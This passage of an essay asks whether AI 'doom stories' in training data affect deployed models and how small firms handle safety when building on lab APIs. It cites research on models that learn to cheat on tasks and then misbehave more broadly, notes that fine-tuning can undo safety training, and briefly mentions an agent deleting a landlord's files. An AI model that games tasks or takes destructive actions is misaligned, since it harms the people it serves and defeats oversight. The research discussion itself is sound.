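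On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, though with smaller gaps. On most tests of realistic conversation, the copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. On one test, about concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

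This seriously challenges the idea that doom stories make real products worse. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. But in the smaller models, Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from about 500 million tokens added near the end of training, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the weaker result. Timing might explain it, since OpenAI added its documents only after the model's main training on web text.

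AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, considers the early training text "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and expects later training to matter much more. Other evidence suggests the early text may have some effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research at Anthropic on models that learn to cheat on tasks and then misbehave in other ways. Training the models on documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character kept the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour.

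Even if doom stories did affect models, they would change how much safety work a product needs. That would not be crowding out, because people could still spend the same number of hours on it. The stories would also create a new routine task of checking what the training data teaches a model about AI. This task has downsides, since training each of the small models took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, and the good examples lowered average scores on general ability by two to four percentage points.

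### Small firms that build on other companies' models

The firm that sells software to landlords is much more like an IoT start-up than a frontier lab. It has few staff, a customer waiting for the product, and little power over its supplier. Its founders may read about the risk of human extinction from AI, but they can do nothing about it in their work.

Such a firm usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model accessed this way may lack many of the safeguards in the lab's own chatbot. The firm then becomes responsible for safety. Labs publish guidance and other companies sell tools, but Strauss and colleagues found almost no research on how widely or how well small firms use them.

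The supplier may not see what goes wrong either. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025, Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing private details, covered users of the company's app but not businesses that used its API. Such a business could assume that the lab had made the model safe, while the lab assumed that the business would check its own product. One IoT developer similarly relied on Google's security.

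The doom story could add to this confusion. A founder may read that a model passed a long series of safety tests and conclude that it is safe for his product, even though many of those tests covered weapons and hacking. None of them would show whether the model ranks a broken boiler below a dripping tap. No study has measured how often small firms make this mistake.

Some firms also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. In a summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, the researchers report that harmless fine-tuning weakened the effects of post-training, and their models moved back towards their earlier rates of harmful choices. If commercial models do the same, a firm that trains one on old repair requests could undo some of the supplier's safety work without noticing. OpenAI's results give reason to doubt that the effect is large, since the early documents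 made little difference to its model outside the multiple-choice questions.

The comparison isn't perfect even for these firms. A sensor stays the same after installation, but a supplier can change a model overnight, so a checklist that a start-up completes once before launch isn't enough. A small AI firm can also get protection from the lab that it couldn't have built itself, such as when OpenAI's monitoring catches an agent that deletes a landlord's files.

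VIRT-EU's practical conclusions apply well here. Small firms need time, money and an outside reason to act on them more than they need another warning about the future. The landlords' software firm could keep 200 repair requests with known answers and rerun them whenever it fine-tunes the model or its supplier releases a new version. A landlord who asked to see the results before renewing the contract would give the firm a commercial reason to keep running the tests.
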